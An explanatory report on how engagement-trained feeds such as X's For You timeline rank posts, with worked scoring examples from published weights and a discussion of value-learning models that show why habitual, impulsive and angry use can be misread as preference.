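# Engagement-trained recommender systems that mistake compulsive use for preference

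## How an engagement-trained feed decides what a user wants

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a Facebook or X feed, the next clip on TikTok or YouTube, or the rows of films on a streaming service. Large services need one because they hold far more than anyone could look at. When Twitter described its own system in 2023, it reported a supply of roughly 500 million posts a day. An average user of the service, now called X, sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Most large recommenders choose items by learning from engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and session length.

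Engagement data is easy to collect and often a fair guide to what users want, since people tend to click on what interests them. But someone may watch forty short videos in bed and wish afterwards that they had slept, and the log of that night can look just like the log of someone who thoroughly enjoyed all forty. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the situation to a party where a guest empties a bowl of potato chips and the host, seeing this, refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would move the bowl. The host means well but may have misread the guest. Business incentives may add to the problem, but even a platform that wanted only to make its users happy could make the same mistake, because the mistake is in its model of the user.

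### From a large pool to a ranked feed

Most of these feeds share the same design. X's For You feed, the default timeline, is a useful example because the company has published much of its code.

The process starts with retrieval, which narrows all the available items to a pool small enough to examine one by one. According to X, a component called Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and another called Phoenix searches everyone else's posts for likely matches. Phoenix represents the user as a list of numbers, learned partly from long-run behavior and partly from recent activity (the last 128 posts the user engaged with, in the version that Social Media Today described in January 2026). It represents each post in a similar way. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, reports that a few thousand candidates come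 out of this step. Past behavior therefore shapes the feed before ranking begins, and a subject that a person cares about but has never clicked on may not be in the pool at all.

A ranking model then predicts what this particular user would do with each candidate. On X it makes about sixty predictions per post, including the chance of a like, reply, repost, copied link or new follow, the chance that the user will mute, block or report, and how many seconds the user will spend looking. In an engineering post about Facebook Reels, Meta describes its main ranker in similar terms, as one large model with many outputs. These predictions can be very accurate, but they are predictions of behavior, and correctly predicting that someone will reply to a post doesn't show that the post was worth their time.

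To put the posts in order, the system has to turn all those numbers into one. It does so with a value formula, a weighted sum of the predicted behaviors:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

and so on through the list. The model learns the probabilities from data. The weights come from people at the company, who write them into a configuration file and, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, tend to change them frequently. This is the point at which a forecast of behavior becomes a judgment of worth, and better forecasting cannot repair a bad judgment here. If the formula gives too much credit for replies, a more accurate reply predictor will only find the wrong posts more reliably.

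After computing the sum, X's August 2026 code multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, cuts an author's second post in the same batch to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%, and spaces out similar posts. Fifty posts remain. Visibility rules then remove a few more, and 35 reach the user.

The service then records how the user reacts, and engineers train later versions of the models on that record. Recent activity also goes straight into the next round of retrieval and prediction, without retraining. According to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, a model trained on such a record learns that posts with many likes, replies or retweets are likely to interest other people. The record is biased because it covers only what the feed showed. A system that starts out showing someone quarrels will collect plenty of evidence about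 how that person responds to quarrels, and very little about how they would have responded to something else.

### Behavior as evidence of what people want

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from evidence and acts on the result. An engagement-trained recommender fits that description even if nobody set out to build a value learner. Its code has no variable for the user's wants, but it uses evidence about a person to score each item and serves the items with the highest scores. Those scores surely stand partly for advertising revenue, and one could object that they stand for nothing else. Still, companies present the ranking as a reading of people's interests (Meta calls its aim "interest matching"), and the user gets the same feed whichever description is accurate.

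An engagement-trained feed infers what users want from what they do. This inference relies on revealed preference, the assumption from economics that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues find this assumption in nearly all the ways platforms model their users. The assumption is reasonable, since someone who has ordered fish every Friday for ten years probably likes fish, and choosing requires giving something up in a way that talking doesn't. The usual alternative is stated preference, or what people say they want when asked. This evidence is scarcer, and it can be wrong because people answer carelessly or describe the person they would like to be. When people's behavior and answers disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is misleading.

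This report judges engagement signals against reflective value, the worth of an item by the person's own considered judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt much the same standard. They model the user as two selves, one impulsive and one that looks ahead, and count the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This choice is open to dispute, because it is not obvious why the self who planned the evening should outrank the self who is enjoying it. But without some such standard, nobody could be said to have watched more than they wanted, and people often say this about themselves.

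Compulsive use here means use that continues against the person's own considered wishes. The term is not a clinical diagnosis, and it does not mean heavy use. A student who spends twenty minutes a day on an app, each time having just resolved not to, uses it compulsively, while a retired man who watches four hours of chess videos a day and would defend spending his time that way does not.

### Habit, impulse and outrage

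Behavior can part company with reflective value in several ways, and a log of engagement runs them together.

Suppose a woman opens the same app at the bus stop every morning out of habit, without deciding to. She scrolls until the bus comes, and by the time she sits down she can't name a single post. The service has logged a session, some seconds of viewing and perhaps a like or two. Her behavior is mostly a response to being at the bus stop and is evidence of almost nothing about the posts, yet the ranker will treat whatever she happened to scroll past as something she was drawn to.

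Someone acting on impulse, like a person who keeps eating potato chips, does want the thing at that moment. A man means to watch one video before bed, but the clip ends on a tease, the next one starts, and he wants to see it. If asked at ten o'clock whether he wished to be watching at midnight, he would have said no, and at breakfast he says no again. A system that infers from his viewing that the next clip appeals to him is right about that moment, but it leaves out what he wants at other times.

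Outrage is different again, because the behavior may be wholly deliberate. Suppose a woman sees a post containing a lie about her town and spends ten minutes writing a careful rebuttal. She chose to reply and might well stand by it the next day, but she wanted to correct the lie and would have preferred that nobody had posted it. A ranker that counts her reply as interest in such posts will show her more of them. NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs* reports on a study of 715 American X users, which found that people's likes generally fitted their stated values while their replies often went to posts they disagreed with.

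These cases call for different corrections. Habitual scrolling should count for very little as evidence about the items. An impulsive view is evidence of a want, but one the user may overrule. The formula may count an angry reply in a post's favor when it should count against the post. A single evening's session can include all three.

### One ranking, worked by hand

On March 31, 2023, Twitter published the code of its recommender and, separately, the weights in its value formula. It was the first major social media platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute article. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click through to the author's profile and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, according to the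 *Engagement Weight Calculator*. These weights were already a revision of those in an earlier reading, *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, which valued a plain reply at 27 retweets.

Now take two posts and ignore every behavior except likes and replies. Post A is a photograph of somebody's vegetable garden. The model gives this user a 10% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of replying. Post B is a sneer at cyclists, with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. The scores under the 2023 weights are:

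Post A: (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 13.5) = 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185

Post B: (0.02 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 13.5) = 0.01 + 0.675 = 0.685

Post B, the argument, ranks first by a wide margin, even though the user is five times as likely to like the garden post. With these probabilities, the two posts would tie if a reply had a weight of 1, twice that of a like. Post B ranks first at any higher weight, and Twitter's was 13.5.

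Replies are rare, so they need a large weight if their small probability is to affect the total at all. JOPR reports that the 2026 code states this reason explicitly. The weights therefore shouldn't be read as Twitter's opinion that a reply is worth 27 likes. A popular claim in 2026 that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) rests on the same misreading. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this viewer will take the action, not by the number of reports or likes a post has received. The reason for the large reply weight doesn't change which of the two posts comes first.

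The 2023 weights are out of date. According to Social Media Today, X let the published code go without updates for nearly three years, then replaced it in January 2026 with the code of a new system built around a version of its Grok language model. *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* quotes the company's claim that it had removed every hand-engineered feature, but the new system kept the weighted sum. In May, X (2026) added an end-to-end pipeline, and in August it published a far larger body of code that included the current weights. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. Readers quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside the company can confirm that the live feed runs on the published settings.

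In the August 2026 weights, as Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives them, a like still stands at 0.5 but a reply has fallen to 5. There is also a bonus for friends. When two people follow each other, an original post by one of them can earn the other's predicted reply an extra 15, for a total of 20. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the reason in a post that Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces: the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and the company knew that angry replies were causing it. (He called the change a 15-fold boost. On JOPR's reading of the code it is an addition of 15 to a base of 5, so fourfold.) The same two posts come out like this:

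| | Post A (garden) | Post B (cyclists) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 5% |
| Score, 2023 weights | 0.185 | 0.685 |
| Score, August 2026 weights | 0.100 | 0.260 |
| August 2026, A from a mutual follow, B from a stranger | 0.250 | 0.195 |

The lower reply weight narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The garden post wins only in the last row, where the friend bonus raises its score and the 0.75 discount for strangers lowers the sneering post's. If both posts came from mutual follows, the sneering post would win again, by 1.01 to 0.25. The user is the same in every row, but changes to the company's settings change which post the feed ranks as the one this person would most like to see.

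The formula does penalize posts that the user is likely to mark "not interested." In August 2026, a predicted press of that button had a weight of about −43, so in the plain August comparison Post A would overtake Post B if the model gave Post B just a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of that press. This is a strong correction for people who use the button, but someone who argues with bad posts and never opens the menu gives the model replies and no presses.

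X has kept adjusting its algorithm. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an outside commentator, reads the December 2026 code as giving a like a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72. He also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies. A labelled post would get no credit for predicted replies, but one switch is missing from the public code, and he could not confirm that the rule was live. If it is, it should catch a post that ends "agree or disagree?", though it is less clear whether it would catch a sincere sneer at cyclists.

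### From clicks to watch time to interactions

Companies have long known that their measures of engagement mislead, and they have changed those measures largely to fix this. Early recommenders relied on clicks. But users click before they watch, so clicks measure the appeal of a title and thumbnail, and video makers learned to promise things their videos did not contain. In 2012 YouTube shifted its recommendations towards watch time, reasoning that viewers misled by a thumbnail soon leave. In 2016 the YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin described a later neural-network version. In training, it weighted each clicked video by how long the viewer had watched, so the ranker learned to estimate expected watch time instead of the chance of a click.

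Ranking by watch time addressed the problem of viewers deceived into clicking, but it still counted viewing from inertia, such as the forty videos in bed, as a success. Facebook's January 2018 change was aimed at a similar problem. The company said it would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially comments and exchanges among friends and family, over passive consumption of articles and video, and Mark Zuckerberg warned that he expected time on the service to fall. Writing a comment takes effort, so counting comments screens out a good deal of absent-minded scrolling, but angry comments take effort too. Weighting interactions therefore gave more protection against habit but left the feed more exposed to outrage, as in the cyclist example.

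Since then the large services have diverged. Meta has added a model trained on survey answers to the value formula for Reels, while X has turned back towards viewing time. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long a user will look at a post, and a retrieval model that finds posts people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X had not disclosed how much the new models would count relative to existing signals. Viewing time was a minor term in the August code, where each predicted second had a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that an outrageous claim can hold a reader as well as a useful explanation can. Narayanan made a similar point in 2023 for the Knight First Amendment Institute.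 He counted it in Twitter's favor that its formula appeared to leave out viewing time, because people will stare at trash they would never choose to share.

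## Working out what the system infers from habitual, impulsive and angry use

When a feed ranks a post sneering at cyclists above one about a vegetable garden, it acts on an inference about what the user wants. One way to test such an inference is to invent a person whose wants are known, specify the system's learning rule, and check whether the rule recovers those wants. Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of rule. A noise-based learner treats departures from the best choice as random error, while an agency-based learner treats the person as a capable but limited agent and infers which goal the behavior serves well.

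### The same 80% from different people

The usual noise-based rule is the logit rule, also called Boltzmann choice because the formula comes from physics. It assumes that people pick each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For a choice between a short clip and a documentary:

chance of clip = e^(β × clip's value) ÷ [e^(β × clip's value) + e^(β × documentary's value)]

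β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare. Choices between these two options can't separate β from the scale on which the learner measures value, so we can set β = 1. The person then picks an option that is better by 1 73% of the time. The rule allows for slips of the thumb and makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in value, which seems right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say it fits human behavior better on various data sets.

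Suppose a user picks the clip 80% of the time. Dividing the chance of the clip by the chance of the documentary gives 4, and taking the logarithm gives the difference in value:

clip's value − documentary's value = ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The learner infers that the clip is better for this user by 1.39, and a feed that acts on the result will show more clips.

Now take a user for whom the documentary is better by 1, judged by reflective value. The clip also has temptation, meaning a pull on choice beyond its reflective value, and for her this pull is 2.39. Her choices respond to the sum of the two, so the clip has a net advantage of 2.39 − 1 = 1.39 and she picks it 80% of the time. The learner gets the same data from her and returns the same answer. Many other combinations would do equally well:

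| Clip's reflective value minus the documentary's | Clip's extra temptation | How often the user picks the clip | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.39 | 0 | 80% | +1.39 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | +1.39 |
| −1 | 2.39 | 80% | +1.39 |
| −3 | 4.39 | 80% | +1.39 |

Real rankers don't output values like these, but a feed that sorts items by how likely the user is to pick them makes the same mistake as the logit learner, even without an explicit model of the user. Under the logit rule, a higher value always means a higher chance of being picked, so sorting by predicted chance gives the same order as sorting by inferred value.

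A large platform can't correct this error by collecting more data, which only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The standard error of the estimate after n choices is 1 ÷ √(n × 0.8 × 0.2), or 2.5 ÷ √n. After 100 choices, the 95% interval for the clip's advantage runs from 0.90 to 1.88. After 10,000 it runs from 1.34 to 1.44, and after a million from 1.381 to 1.391. For the user in the third row, the correct value is −1, so all three intervals are centered 2.39 too high.

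Averaging a user's choices cancels errors in different directions, such as accidental taps, but temptation stays in the average because it pushes the user towards the clip every time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out more generally that repeated suboptimal actions mislead a learner that assumes errors are random. Adding data from similar users doesn't help if the same clips tempt them too.

Testing the model's predictions won't reveal the problem, because the model correctly predicts that this user will pick the clip 80% of the time. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay on models with hidden quantities, distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but does badly on new data. It proposes a stricter test: whether the inferred value also predicts well in a wide variety of other situations. A platform could turn off autoplay, or have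 people pick their evening viewing at lunchtime. The clip's share should stay about the same if it really is better by 1.39, and fall if she was picking it out of temptation.

### Asking which goal the behavior serves

An agency-based learner assumes that people are usually good at getting what they want, so someone who has a goal should do better at it than somebody acting at random. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, turns this into a formula in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a technical article on agents that reason about a world containing themselves.

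The formula compares policies. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after every possible history of actions and observations. Write G for the person regarded as a program, ⌜G⌝ for the code of that program, and G* for the policy it actually carries out. U is a candidate utility function, and ξ is a baseline distribution from which to draw random policies, each called π. How well the person serves U is then:

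g(G | U) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ} [ U(⌜G⌝, π) ≥ U(⌜G⌝, G*) ]

The probability in the formula is the chance that a random policy does at least as well by U as the person does. The rarer such policies are, the higher the score. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, and each extra bit means that half as many random policies keep up. (Kosoy's own definition uses losses in place of utilities, so its inequality runs the other way. It also includes a prior ζ over how the world works, and computes expected losses under that prior.)

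This score alone would let in absurd goals. Anybody is unbeatable at "doing exactly what I did." Kosoy's proposed alignment protocol, which would have an AI identify its user and then work out the user's goals, therefore adds a penalty for complexity. *PreDCA*, an online discussion of the protocol, gives the resulting probability that G has utility function U:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) ÷ Pr_{π∼ξ} [ U(⌜G⌝, π) ≥ U(⌜G⌝, G*) ]

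K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the probability of the goal. On a log scale, a goal's score is g minus K.

A man means to watch one video before bed and is still watching at midnight. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 random policies yields as much watch time as his, because someone tapping at random would soon leave the app, and that 1 in 20 yields as much reflective value. If the two goals are equally complex, the measure favors "wants watch time" over "wants reflective value" by a factor of 50 (1,000 ÷ 20). The scores are 9.97 bits for watch time and 4.32 bits for reflective value.

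The penalty could offset this if the shortest program for reflective value were at least 5.64 bits shorter than the one for watch time, but that seems unlikely. Watch time is a running total of seconds, while reflective value requires a description of what this man would endorse after thinking it over. If that description makes its program 100 bits longer than the one for watch time, the odds against reflective value grow from 50:1 to (50 × 2^100):1. A commenter in the *PreDCA* discussion raises the same difficulty. Happiness measured by chemical states in the brain is plausibly a simpler goal than the happiness people would value if they were much smarter, and the average person's behavior serves both about equally well, so the measure would pick the cruder goal.

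Defenders of the proposal can object to the baseline, since the figure of 1 in 1,000 came from imagining a random tapper. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests a simplicity prior for ξ, which gives more weight to policies with short programs, such as "keep watching whatever comes next". That policy also produces more watch time than the man did, because he stopped at midnight. If policies of that sort make up 1 in 8 of the baseline, his score for watch time can't exceed 3 bits, and the factor of 50 in favor of watch time becomes a factor of 2.5 in favor of reflective value. But "never open the app" is a short program too. If it would have left him better off, the 1 in 20 also has to rise, perhaps to 1 in 8 as well, and the decision again depends on the complexity penalty. So the choice of baseline matters a great deal, but changing it doesn't reliably produce the right answer.

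A separate reason to use a simplicity prior is that, as another commenter notes, a uniform baseline might lead the measure to assign a person the goal of acting exactly as a copy of their brain would. Describing the copy takes a fixed number of bits, while each further action makes a random match rarer, so this empty goal eventually scores higher than all the others. A simplicity prior removes that advantage.

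A more promising reply is that one evening is too little behavior to show what the man wants. Kosoy's policies cover everything a person does. Over a year, the same man goes to work during hours when he could be watching, sets an alarm, and perhaps starts charging his phone in the kitchen. Someone who wanted watch time would do none of this. Few simple policies would do as well as he does at keeping a job and seeing his friends, though plenty would produce more watch time. This seems right about the man, but it is less useful to a recommender, which typically has a record of the evening and little else.

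The proposal is also still theoretical. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The *PreDCA* discussion responds that a capable AI would make increasingly well-informed guesses about it. According to an update to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the research program behind the measure, there are still more open problems ready for work than researchers to take them on.

### Why behavior cannot separate goals from errors

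The two kinds of learner fail on the same evening because each must assume something about how people turn wants into actions, and neither can check its assumption from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this. They modeled a person as a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π. An observer who has the policy tries to infer both R and p from it.

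Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Any set of wants is therefore compatible with any behavior, given a suitable set of errors. The user who picks clips 80% of the time could like clips and choose sensibly, prefer documentaries and give in to temptation, care about neither and act by rote, or even detest clips and systematically choose what she detests. All four explanations fit the log perfectly. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the policy completely, so more observation of the same kind cannot help.

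The paper argues that picking the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. Three silly explanations are among the simplest available: that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and that the person wants the exact opposite and acts to get as little of it as possible. Each needs only a description of the behavior plus a few lines of code. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Reversing the signs of both the wants and the planner in such an explanation produces another that is about as simple, but with each want replaced by its opposite.

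The result is limited because simplicity depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations really are complex, but label this a conjecture. Still, another result they use shows why the problem matters. Whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward function, some possible reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

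Kosoy's measure rules out the silly explanations of a person's behavior. If the person wants nothing, every random policy does as well as theirs, so g is zero. It is also zero if they want the opposite of what they do. The explanation that they want to do exactly what they did gets a high g, but its large K counts against it. The measure assumes that people are competent at pursuing their goals, which is the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot be learned from observation. This is a problem for feeds because people are also competent at pursuing temptations, such as the next clip.

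Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as approximately rational behavior. They review several attempts to supply them. Owain Evans and co-authors built particular biases, such as overvaluing the near future, into the model and estimated them together with the preferences. Other researchers had a model learn how people plan from cases where their goals were already known. An assumption of this kind can let a system infer much more about what people want, but a wrong one can lead it to make a disastrous decision with high confidence.

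New kinds of data can also help separate preference from temptation, but only with an added assumption. Suppose the platform asks the clip-watcher each morning to choose what she will watch that evening, and she picks the documentary 73% of the time. The logit rule then puts the documentary ahead by 1. If the morning choice is free of temptation, subtracting the morning estimate from the evening one gives the size of the temptation, 1.39 − (−1) = 2.39. But if her morning picks describe the person she would like to be, the 2.39 partly measures the gap between that ideal and what she actually prefers. Using the data this way therefore means assuming in advance that her morning choices are the better guide to her preferences.

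People constantly make such judgments about one another and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. Economists have faced the same difficulty. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues observe that leaving people alone does little about their mistakes, while nudging them requires assumptions about what is good for everyone. They propose using algorithms as thought partners that help each person reach their own considered view. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), critics have for years questioned the more basic assumption that a utility function is the right thing to look for, with little effect on the dominant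 practice in AI alignment.

### The inversion problem

Platforms have to choose what to recommend before philosophers settle what people really want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) proposes that platforms treat the gap between behavior and wants as a problem in applied psychology. Its example is a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and limits how many they eat by buying only small bags, but the pantry treats eating as a preference and starts ordering large ones.

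They call this an inversion problem because the goal involves a mental state that the data don't directly measure, so the designer has to work backwards from behavior to the state. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander has only the times at which echoes return, and can't interpret them without using physics to work out the speed of sound at a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting clicks requires psychology in the same way, but this is easier to miss because a click already looks like a statement of interest. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, make a similar diagnosis, blaming psychological biases in the choices that algorithms learn from.

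*The Inversion Problem* describes an audit of Facebook in the United States, which found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the content. Yet when surveyed about which posts they would like to see, users seemed to value the two groups' posts equally. A second audit, in India, found the same pattern between Hindu users and their Muslim friends. Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the pattern to automatic behavior, since people scroll quickly and quick reactions tend to favor people like themselves. Facebook's friend suggestions, which rest on slower choices, didn't show the pattern. That comparison is suggestive at best, because choosing a friend differs from scrolling in more ways than speed. But in a laboratory experiment, putting people under time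 pressure in a simplified recommender seemed to increase the bias.

The first proposed remedy is to use several behaviors together. Clicking is fairly automatic, while reading an article to the end or commenting on it takes more deliberation. If a kind of post gets many clicks but few full reads, relying on prediction alone will probably be misleading for that kind of post. Giving more weight to the slower behaviors should help, though even the slowest behavior in the log is partly automatic. Suppose the bias is 30 points in clicks, 20 in full reads and 10 in comments. In a fully considered choice, it could be zero or it could level off at 8. The data stop at comments, so estimating the remaining bias requires a mathematical model of automatic behavior. Psychology rarely offers one, because its theories mostly predict the direction of an effect and not its size.

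A platform can also ask a small sample of users what they want, in a way that encourages them to think, and learn how their answers relate to their behavior. It can then apply that relationship to everyone else. If 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes don't, a modest survey can reveal this, and the pantry can use the result for millions of customers. The method assumes that the relationship stays stable and that the sample covers the relevant kinds of people and posts.

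Neither remedy needs to be perfect to help. Search engines face a simpler version of the problem of inferring preferences from behavior, because people click on results near the top even when better ones are lower down. Eye-tracking studies measured this position bias, and engineers improved rankings by allowing for it, even though they could not tell exactly what each searcher wanted. Feed designers could likewise treat some kinds of content as ambiguous, and require more evidence before inferring from heavy use that people like it.

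Kleinberg and Mullainathan also distinguish inversion from balancing several objectives. An engineer can change how a value formula weights likes, replies and viewing time, but if none of these measures what the user wants, no set of weights is guaranteed to recover it. In 2023 the paper's authors knew of no formal techniques that combined psychology and machine learning to solve inversion problems.

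### Three kinds of use, three different mistakes

If the woman at the bus stop opens the same app on 19 mornings out of 20, a noise-based learner using the logit rule infers that she prefers opening it to leaving it closed by ln 19, or 2.94, more than twice the clip's advantage over the documentary. That is a large preference to attribute to someone who barely notices what she is doing. The learner may do better with individual posts. She scrolls past them at much the same pace, so random differences in where she pauses should average out over many mornings. The effect of position won't average out, because the posts at the top of the feed get her attention before the bus comes.

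An agency-based learner would infer little from this behavior, which is suitably modest. Almost any policy passes the time until a bus arrives, and if half of all random policies would have shown her posts as good as the ones she saw, the goal of seeing good posts scores only one bit. With a uniform baseline, though, the measure may infer that she wants to open this app at this bus stop, since few random policies do so as reliably. On the inversion view, the platform should look for signs of automatic use, such as daily sessions in which she never searches for anything, saves anything or reads to the end. It could also check what happens when her routine changes. If she takes a new job and the morning sessions stop, the bus stop was probably their main cause.

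For impulsive use, the clip and the documentary show what a noise-based learner does, and the man still watching at midnight shows how an agency-based learner can go wrong if it has data only from the app. The inversion approach has the most to offer here, because impulsive people often leave evidence of their other intentions. The man may have saved a lecture that afternoon and never opened it, or set a time limit and overridden it at eleven. A platform that compares those slower choices with what he watched on autoplay has some evidence of temptation, but it still has to decide how much weight to give the slower choices. The two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues makes a start on the mathematics by working out when longer sessions mean more value and when they mean less.

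Some of these conclusions are reversed when people use the feed in anger. Suppose the woman who rebuts lies about her town replies to 6 in 10 such posts and to 1 in 10 of all others. Under the logit rule, the difference in her inclination to reply is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) − ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or 2.60. This may be quite an accurate measure of how much more she wants to reply to the lies, and her replies need not involve any temptation or bias. The feed makes a mistake when it treats her choice between answering a lie and letting it stand as a choice to see the lie.

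An agency-based learner can do well when a user spends ten minutes writing a careful rebuttal to a lie, because the rebuttal is much better explained by a goal of correcting the lie than of enjoying it. But on a feed that rewards replies, arguing with such posts also brings her more of them, so a learner that scores her behavior by its actual results might infer that this was her aim. Kosoy's definition can avoid this error because it evaluates policies under a prior about how the world works. If the prior gives little weight to feeds that serve more of whatever people argue with, the learner won't infer that she is seeking out lies. Someone still has to choose that prior, and it would have to be different for a troll who understands how the feed works.

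Triangulating between quick and slow behaviors does worst on this case because, like Facebook's shift toward comments, it would treat her rebuttal as especially good evidence that she wants such posts. To tell a hostile reply from a friendly one, the platform would have to read the reply or ask her whether she was glad to have seen the post.

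## Checking whether longer sessions mean more value

A long session looks like better evidence of enjoyment than a single click, since a bored user can leave at any time. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model to work out when that reasoning holds. The user in the model has the two selves mentioned earlier, an impulsive one and a forward-looking one that knows how such sessions usually go. The platform's only goal is to make this user happy, but it can observe only how long she stays.

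### Two selves in one session

The user sees items one after another. While she still wants content, an item is worth v on average to her forward-looking self. It takes time she could have spent on something else worth W, so her net gain per item is v − W. After each item, she still wants more with probability q, called the span of the content. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her but still take up her time, so she loses W on each.

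Her forward-looking self would leave at that point, but with probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive self strongly enough that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. This probability is the content's moreishness.

Her session therefore has a wanted part and an overrun. She sees a first item for certain, a second wanted item with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected length of the wanted part is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). The last wanted item carries her into the overrun with probability p, and each item after that carries her further with the same probability, so the overrun averages p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items. She gains v − W on each wanted item and loses W on each item in the overrun:

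S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S is the expected reflective value of the session, net of what she gave up, and T is its expected length in items. The forward-looking self also decides whether to open the app. It doesn't need to know p or q, only how visits tend to turn out. If S is negative, she stays away, and both value and length are zero.

Here are four feeds, all with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

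| Feed | q | p | Value S | Length T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 14 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.9 | 5/6 | 0 | 15 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

An engineer who changes the feed and sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 can't tell whether the user's value has risen to 7 or fallen to 1. If the change made the feed more moreish and the engineer continues in that direction, sessions will lengthen to 15 items and then drop to zero, because past p = 5/6 the user is better off never opening the app. As long as S is positive, making the feed slightly more moreish always lengthens the session, so sessions are longest at the point where the user gets no value from them. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among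 the heaviest users.

The break may be less sharp in practice. In a variant of the model, each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and the forward-looking self responds to a more moreish feed by planning to leave earlier. Average session length then rises, dips each time the planned exit moves one item earlier, and rises again, while value changes smoothly. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models users who withdraw gradually and can come back, so a platform with such users would get some warning.

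### When moreish content is also better

In these examples moreishness only does harm, but a gripping video may be both harder to leave and more worth watching. Suppose that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, with q still at 0.9. Value now rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where the average session is 11 items long, so a designer who removed all the moreishness would make this user worse off. Beyond the peak, value falls back to 5 at p = 0.75 and reaches zero at about p = 0.90, where sessions average about 18.6 items. Value therefore rises with average session length up to 11 items and then falls, but the record of session lengths doesn't show where the fall begins.

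Kleinberg and colleagues call the range of possible combinations of p, q and v a content manifold. A platform changes these numbers indirectly, through features it can see, such as the topic or the mix of sources. Each change moves the feed to another point on the manifold, but the platform can't see which one. Whether more engagement means more value depends on the shape of the manifold and the direction of the move. In their party example, the host can safely treat people's eating as a reason to refill the salad, but not the chips.

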